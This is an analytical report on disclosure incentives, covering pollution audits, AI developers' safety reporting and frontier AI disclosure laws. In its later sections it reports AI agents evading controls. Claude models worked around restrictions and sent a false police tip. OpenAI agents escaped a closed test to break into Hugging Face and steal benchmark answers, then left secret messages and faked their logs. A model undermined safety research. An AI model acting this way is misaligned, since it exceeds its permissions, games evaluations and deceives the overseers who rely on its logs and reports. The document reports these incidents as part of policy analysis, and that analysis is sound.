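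A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and air pollution hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11.

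The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was under one and a half times. An honest report gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to penalize the pollution it revealed.

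Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without back-checks would let an auditor keep the money and skip the work. With back-checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would choose whom to hire. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring pollution.

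The evidence on two of the parts is weaker because it comes from comparisons that were not randomized. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump at other plants. Auditors who had recently had a back-check became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realized that engineers might check those plants too.

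Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The results cover only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The new rules also did not get more plants to take part. Each year, about 30% of the plants under these rules filed no audit report, although they could legally be closed for not filing.

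### Choosing safeguards

The Gujarat results support changing several incentives at once. Rotation limits how long an auditor can serve one client, which reduces the value of that client's future fees. But the three-year limit did not stop false reports in Gujarat, probably because a lenient auditor could always find work at other plants. Rotation also has a drawback when clients are complicated, since a new auditor must learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year in such cases.

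Liability can add to the penalty for a false report. In Strausz's example with an interest rate of 20%, the certifier takes a bribe of 75 because its future income is worth only 62.5. A fine of 20 would make it refuse if the false report were certain to be discovered. However, Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston found in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* that making certifiers more liable can reduce outsiders' trust when organizations need certification whatever it costs, as when the law requires it. In their model, holding the certified organization liable for its own false statements strongly deters them and increases trust.

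| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, paid up front | Pay that depends on a favorable report | Removes rating inflation in Bolton and colleagues' model, but not shopping or repeat business |
| Payment from a central pool | The client's control over the auditor's income | Part of the successful Gujarat package |
| Random assignment | Auditor shopping and the rewards of a lenient reputation | Part of the Gujarat package; lenient emissions tests show the problem where customers choose |
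| Rotation | Dependence on one client's future fees | A three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports in Gujarat |
| Back-checks | False reports that nobody would otherwise discover | Part of the Gujarat package, with some non-random evidence of a separate effect |
| Bonus for accuracy | Careless work for a fixed fee | Part of the Gujarat package; reported pollution jumped when bonuses began |
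| Publication of every report | Hiding unfavorable results | Theory only |
| Liability | False reports that cost too little | Theory only; liability for the certified organization looks more promising than liability for the certifier |

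## What AI developers have disclosed voluntarily

Before 2026, AI developers mostly decided for themselves what to publish about the risks of their models. Most leading developers now publish a *model card* or *system card*, a report on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Free Systems' online collection *Model Cards* covers 28 of these reports from nine developers, on models dated April 2025 to September 2026. The reports differ widely in what they include, and many leave out what an outsider would need to judge the danger. These disclosures fall short of unraveling, in which all but the worst developers would have published their safety test results.

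### Two indices

The newest broad measurement is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven experts graded nine companies for it, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Grades for information sharing ranged from B+ for Anthropic to D- for DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades measure disclosure only roughly, because their ten indicators also cover a company's lobbying on AI regulation and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

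The institute also sent the companies a survey on matters they had not made public, such as whistleblower policies and outside testing. The five companies that answered had the five highest overall grades. This is only weak evidence of the quality cutoff that disclosure theory predicts, because answering the survey earns credit and gives the graders more information. The gap between the two groups was also tiny. Z.ai, the lowest scorer that answered, got 0.88 out of 4.3, and Alibaba, the highest scorer that did not, got 0.87.

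*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they build, test and distribute their flagship models. A company received one point for each indicator on which it had published enough detail. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

| Company | Information sharing grade, 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey | Transparency index, 2025 |
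|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | B- | yes | 35 |
| Google | B- | yes | 41 |
| Meta | D+ | yes | 31 |
| Z.ai | D | yes | not scored |
| Alibaba | D | no | 26 |
| xAI | D | no | 14 |
| DeepSeek | D- | no | 32 |
| Mistral | D- | no | 18 |

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, but much of this may be due to changes in method. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and many of the new ones are stricter. In 2024 every company prepared its own report, often adding information that had not been public. In 2025 the researchers had to compile reports for six companies, and those companies scored about half as much as the others.

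Some companies, however, disclosed less about the same topics than they had before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data. The number of companies submitting reports also fell, from 14 in 2024 to seven of the 23 that the researchers contacted in 2025.

### Capabilities and risks

Developers publish much more about what their models can do than about the harm those models might cause. Wan and colleagues found this gap in test results but not in simple lists.

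| Published by the company | Capabilities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| A list of those it worked on or considered | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Test results when the model was released | 12 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

More companies listed risks than tested for them and published the results, perhaps because naming a risk commits a company to little. Similarly, eight companies listed their safeguards, but only three published evidence of how well they worked.

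Customers reward good capability results and can try a model themselves, so a developer gains little by hiding poor results. Nearly all developers therefore publish headline capability scores. Disclosure is less complete for the details a reader would need to check those scores. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can inflate a score, just as seeing an exam in advance does.

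Risks are different because they fall partly on people who are not customers, as the factory's pollution did in the earlier example. A company that buys a model to write software gains nothing directly from proof that the model will not help a stranger make a weapon. Wan and colleagues also suggest that publishing a bad result may invite lawsuits.

Disclosure is also uneven after release. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that recommends disclosure practices, found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

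### What safety reports leave out

Tests for dangerous capabilities examine whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting such tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports then available, and each included useful details that the others lacked. All three did poorly at providing examples of the test material and describing the exact test conditions. The conditions matter because a model may do much better with more attempts, better prompts or extra tools.

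A developer can also publish a true result that misleads. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that some developers report results only for models with safeguards switched on. The model then looks less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

More recent reports have similar problems. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, compared Anthropic's 2026 card with its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. OpenAI's and Google's cards had the same problem, and Anthropic's gave more information on some points.

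Developers report even less about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the agents in one index had their own system cards. An agent's planning, memory and tools can create risks that tests of the underlying model miss.

### Late and missing reports

In 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect, three developers released prominent models without a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that a card would follow, and that Google had already tested the model's safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model"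 and would not get a separate system card.

xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later. In the meantime its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said publicly that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not released the results.

Wan and colleagues report that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and did not state which behaviors the model was meant to avoid, though it had done so for Llama 2.

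OpenAI's reason implies that a weaker model needs no report, which is sensible if readers can confirm that it is weaker. Google's reason, that the model was experimental, is harder to accept because people could already use the model and it could have caused real harm.

### Bad news that developers published

Developers sometimes publish findings that make them look worse. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its Claude models had acted on real websites when they should not have, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. One model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. *Fortune* and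 *The Business Times* covered the incident, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Simula found that Anthropic disclosed this quietly, under a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contained comparable setbacks.

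Developers also volunteer information about misuse. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by Anthropic on people who had used its models for surveillance, electronic warfare and weapons software. One case involved a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. OpenAI publishes similar reports.

These disclosures are compatible with unraveling, in which firms with moderately bad news publish it too, but not with a theory in which firms hide everything unfavorable. They also have less flattering explanations. The police and the UK institute already knew some of the facts, so Anthropic could not count on keeping them secret. A misuse report also shows that the developer caught the culprits. And by 2026 some developers were legally required to report serious incidents, so it was no longer clear which disclosures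 were voluntary.

These disclosures don't show how much bad news developers keep private. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' published safety policies. On commitments to share test results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI 64% and Google DeepMind 43%, and the lowest score was 0%. All 12 scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The scores measure promises, which developers can change. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if risks came too close to agreed limits.

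### Cost, secrets and security

The cost of writing a report explains little about why companies don't disclose. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to fill in their reports, and up to two more on request. The company Writer spent about $7 million to $8 million on its model and scored 72. Companies that spend far more on their models can afford to write a report, though one of them declined to take part, saying its team was too busy.

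Trade secrets are a better explanation, at least for silence about how developers build their models. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that figures on computing could help competitors work out its methods. IBM earned all 34 points for data, computing and other inputs, while OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each earned three or fewer. But IBM's model cost only about $10 million and probably contains fewer secrets worth copying, so its openness does not show that the others' secrecy is needless. The most secretive developers also seem to be those that use the most computing power, as we would expect if they had the most to lose.

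Copyright lawsuits give developers a further reason to hide their training data, but legal pressure has also led some to disclose more about it. When an EU duty to summarize training data became enforceable in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries, so many developers could evidently publish something.

Trade secrets explain silence about risk tests less well, since a failed test rarely reveals how to build the model. Security is a stronger reason, because publishing questions from a bioweapons test could help someone misuse a model and would spoil the test for later models. That could justify leaving out examples of test material, but not the overall result or the number of attempts the model had. The security objection is also sometimes weaker than it sounds. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency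 index, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the point, and Wan and colleagues think this reduces security little or not at all.

### Tests that may not exist

When a developer publishes no risk results, readers may be unable to tell whether it has bad results or none. A developer with bad results can then pass for one that never tested, as in Dye's model. Google and xAI could not do this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, because people speaking for them said that the tests had taken place. Skeptical readers should then have assumed the worst until the results appeared.

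In most other cases, the record does not show whether a developer hid its tests or ran none. The transparency index gives a point only if a company both tested for risks before release and published the results, so either kind of developer would get a zero. The Future of Life Institute asked about outside testing in its survey, but the four companies with the lowest overall grades did not answer.

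### An audience that does not punish silence

If customers care about missing information, the developers whose customers care most should disclose most. Wan and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged about 23. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about them. The three highest scorers all serve businesses, although one company declined to take part, saying that such transparency was not appropriate for companies that serve businesses.

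The comparison includes only a few companies, and most of the business-focused ones do not build the most powerful models. They may disclose more because they have fewer secrets. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, not on industry-wide incentives. The wide range of scores only partly supports this, because companies with different customers and secrets also have different incentives.

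Five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, someone penalizes developers that disclose very little, though it may be journalists or officials rather than customers.

### Results that readers cannot compare

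Readers cannot use safety results to pick out a good developer unless the results share a common scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that reports of outside tests varied greatly in format and substance, even within one company. Transparency indices also disagree. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which used AI to score the documentation of 50 models, gave xAI about 80%, among the highest scores, but xAI tied for last in Wan and colleagues' index. A complete report can still describe a weak test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which collects published results, does not try to judge whether a score is good enough for safety.

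However, a common format may not be enough to get companies to disclose. In 2025 Wan and colleagues gave companies a template with sample answers for the first time. The answers became more uniform, but half as many companies took part. This is only weak evidence, because the stricter indicators may have put some companies off.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

| Explanation | What we would expect to see if it were the main one |
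|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Developers publish full details of old models once the secrets have lost their value |
| Security | Developers give governments complete results in confidence and publish the conclusions |
| Doubt about testing | Developers that must list their tests, but not the results, start publishing good results |
| An indifferent audience | Disclosure rises when large customers or insurers demand it |
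| No common scale | Safer developers publish more once everyone uses the same tests |

Researchers have not properly tested any of these predictions on AI developers. When developers don't disclose their data and computing, the existing evidence best fits a wish to protect trade secrets. When they don't disclose risks, weak demand and fear of liability seem more likely reasons, because most developers publish capability results for the same models at the same time. No study has measured what customers believe about a model that has no safety report, so we cannot tell whether they wrongly assume it is safe or buy it knowing it may be dangerous to others.

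## Laws that require frontier AI developers to disclose

California and New York were the first American states to make developers of the most powerful AI models publish safety information. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

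New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. The amended act copies most of California's SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has a similar law. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

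Both state laws apply to *frontier developers*, which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to *large* frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, and only they face the laws' main fines. The EU's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold.

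### Four kinds of disclosure

A *frontier AI framework* is a developer's written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works).

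Second, the developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model no later than the model's release. A large developer's report must also summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

The other two disclosures go to government. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and large developers must regularly send summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Both states exempt these reports from public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents each year from January 2027, and New York will do so from 2028.

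The EU's AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Developers disclose mainly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises their models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
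|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | public; changes published within 30 days | public and "in detail"; changes published within 30 days | to the AI Office; public summary only where needed to manage risks |
| Risk results for each model | public summary by release | public summary by release | report to the AI Office, normally by release; public summary only where needed |
| Incidents | to the state within 15 days | to the state within 72 hours | first report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
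| Risks from internal use | confidential summary, normally every three months | same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | no separate regular report |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

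The laws differ far more in their fines than in their duties. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million, or 3%. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's original act allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

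New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, large developers must register with this office, name their main owners and pay its running costs. The office can write further rules.

### Whether developers must test

SB 53 lists no tests that a developer must run. The report on a new model must summarize the assessments the developer carried out under its own framework, so the developer is bound by the tests it chose to promise. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

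A duty to disclose known results can discourage testing. Under SB 53, a developer could avoid unwelcome results by promising few tests. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, identify this risk in reports on internal use. If the reporting duty depends on a risk assessment but the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company benefits from skipping it or making it less rigorous. SB 53's quarterly summaries cover "any assessment", so a developer that has done no assessments may have nothing to submit.

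Even so, the law makes it harder for a developer with bad results to look like one that never tested. The framework shows which tests the developer has promised to run, and the report at release must summarize the results of those tests. A developer can still choose to learn little about its model, but the public will be able to see that it did.

SB 53 also weakens the excuses that Google and OpenAI gave in 2025 for late or missing reports. A developer can no longer delay a report just by calling a release experimental, because giving outsiders a model to use counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The law also defines frontier models by the amount of computing used, so developers cannot decide for themselves which models qualify. However, outsiders often cannot check that figure.

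The EU comes closer to requiring tests. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The state-of-the-art standard means officials don't have to write a list of tests that would soon be out of date, but it leaves room for dispute about what developers must do. Since the full results go to the AI Office, customers may learn less from a test the EU requires than from one a developer in California runs voluntarily.

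### How vague a framework can be

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. A developer could write that it uses appropriate outside experts where warranted, and it would be hard to show that this doesn't describe an approach. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. That wording, along with the new office's power to make rules, gives a regulator a stronger basis for challenging a vague description.

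The duty to comply with the framework gives developers a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer promises that outside testers will spend 100 hours on every model before release, and another promises "appropriate" outside testing. If each arranges only 80 hours, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. Skeptical readers would correct for this by assuming the least that "appropriate" could mean, as the buyers do in Grossman's model. Without such readers, the more precise developer takes on a legal risk and gets little in return.

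The first public allegation of a violation involved unclear wording in the developer's own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

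Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This is the stronger objection, because a developer that waits until release to decide what its promise means already knows the test results and can choose an interpretation that the model satisfies.

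OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model can work independently for long periods, and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. Even a clearly worded condition would therefore have been hard for an outsider to check. The Attorney General's office, the only body that can sue for fines under SB 53, declined to say whether it was investigating.

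### What a redaction reveals

Both states let a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A marked redaction tells readers that the developer has information it is not sharing, so the developer cannot pretend to have none. But it also gives the developer an acceptable reason to withhold bad results. Suppose test results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, readers value a model at the result they expect, and half of developers redact their results for genuine security reasons, whether the results are good or bad. The rest can falsely claim such a reason. If readers cannot tell the two groups apart, the calculation is the same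 as in Dye's model with half of sellers uninformed, and developers without a genuine reason redact any result below about 41. If only one developer in ten has a genuine reason, the cutoff falls to about 24.

Readers can therefore again draw inferences from what a developer withholds, but only to the extent that they can judge the stated reason. They can easily accept security as a reason for withholding the questions in a bioweapons test, but should be suspicious if a developer withholds the overall result as a trade secret. Prosecutors could also later compare the published version with the copy of the full document, a risk that a developer with a weak excuse has to consider for five years.

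Summaries leave a larger gap in disclosure. The law requires developers to mark what they cut from a document, but they can leave a bad result out of a summary without any visible sign. The main protection against this is the ban on misleading statements.

### Making safety claims harder to fake

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both ban false statements. Grossman's argument needs such a ban so that readers can trust what developers disclose. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not mislead the public about its compliance with its framework. The ban probably covers some half-truths too, such as publishing a reassuring test result without mentioning that the safeguards were on.

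A statement does not break the rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects developers who make honest mistakes in a young science. It also means that the state must investigate what the developer knew, and most of that evidence is inside the company.

The maximum fine of $1 million limits how well the ban deters false claims. Suppose a false claim would bring a developer $20 million in business, and the state would discover and prove one false claim in ten. The expected fine is at most $100,000. Even if the state caught every false claim, a single $1 million fine would not remove the profit. The ban makes safety claims credible mainly if a developer caught making a false claim would also lose customers or face other lawsuits.

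Employees can make violations more likely to be exposed. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

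These protections cover a small group of employees, those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Other workers keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. An engineer outside the safety team who sees something dangerous but legal therefore has weaker protection, and this gap matters more when the safety law itself prohibits little.

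The protected whistleblower reports go to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers, so they help the state check a developer's claims but do not inform customers directly. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protections, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note in *The new frontier*. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to violations of the AI Act.

### The incident that California did not count

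The first big test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, one unreleased, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

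At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident involve actual harm: stolen model weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The break-in caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage.

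The fourth type requires no harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, it must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and it must do so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought that the incident might meet the first two conditions, but they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evaluators METR later found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to establish. The final condition is still the hardest to establish, because it requires inferring catastrophic risk from a limited theft.

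Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should not make deception or increased risk a condition for reporting an incident, because the state often needs a report to find out whether either is present. They suggest that developers should file a short report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced dangerous capabilities or exposes a security failure. A wide definition would add little work for developers, because the required report contains only the date, a brief description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

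The Office of Emergency Services answered that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it means the state must rely on companies to volunteer warnings of this kind. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their systems had entered other organizations' computers, and according to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those either.

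OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that developers will voluntarily disclose bad news, because the victim had already published. Arnold and Llerena also warn that companies that disclose attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

European law might not have required a report either. The code calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one is hurt. But the AI Act excludes testing models before they reach the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether a closed test that escapes into the real world falls under that exclusion.

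### The first year of enforcement

Outsiders can see only part of the first year's record. Developers have published frameworks and system cards, but reports on incidents and internal use are confidential, and California's first combined figures are not due until January 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

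California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was already preparing for enforcement in February, when he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program, according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In August he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, as it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

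Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026) and stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

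A public nuisance claim does not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident, and SB 53 expressly preserves other legal remedies. California does not appear to have collected any fine under SB 53, so the strongest response to the incident has come from general powers the state already had, which it used after the facts were public. Disclosure may still have helped, because prosecutors can compare a company's published safety claims with its conduct.

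The most detailed study of how to put SB 53 into practice is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then verify the developers' claims. Singer and colleagues argue that California's early choices will shape this system for years. These choices include which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports.

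The rules for checking disclosures are less developed than the rules requiring them. California's SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect a developer or demand more documents. Arnold and Llerena recommend that states add investigative powers. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand information from a developer, evaluate its model and restrict the model's sale. The Carnegie report recommends that the government build more capacity to evaluate models and receive enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which may give its advice some weight there, and another has since joined Anthropic.

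OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* links the request to the summer's incidents. A developer that already publishes a lot may gain from a stricter mandate, since its rivals would have to do the same. The request could therefore reflect concern about safety, commercial interest, or both.

### Cost and security

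Opponents of disclosure laws argue that they burden companies, especially small ones, and that a different law in every state multiplies the work. SB 53 limits the burden by accepting existing system cards and reserving most duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. If compliance cost such a company $3 million a year, that would be less than 0.6% of its revenue. The revenue threshold also means that a small company with a dangerous model has to disclose much less.

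Differing state laws have become less of a problem since New York adopted California's definitions. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed an earlier, stricter state bill, still argues that regulation should be federal. California's SB 53 allows for federal rules on incident reports by letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

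The security objection is that public reports could help attackers or weapon makers, and that a state office holding confidential reports would be a target for spies. Redacting the public reports addresses most of the first concern. For the second, SB 53 limits access to reports on internal use to staff who need to know what is in them.

Such restrictions can go too far. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws limit how officials may share assessments of internal use, although those assessments may contain the earliest signs of a threat to national security. A state emergency office can do little about such a threat alone. If it cannot pass on the warning, developers bear the burden of reporting with almost no benefit to the public.

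### Compelled speech and xAI's lawsuit

A law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak, so it can be challenged under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts compelled speech. The main test of this objection in AI concerns a different California law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data.

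xAI sued in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint that the law is a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". This is a proprietary cost of the kind in Verrecchia's model. xAI argues that the law takes its property as well as compelling its speech, and its claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

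On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and argued its case there on November 18. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), so the law remains in force against xAI.

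California told the appeals court that transparency serves "an important governmental interest", as quoted in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, supports the state. It argues in a brief, described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that companies now control what the public knows about AI systems and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions. The campaign group CAIDP says in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

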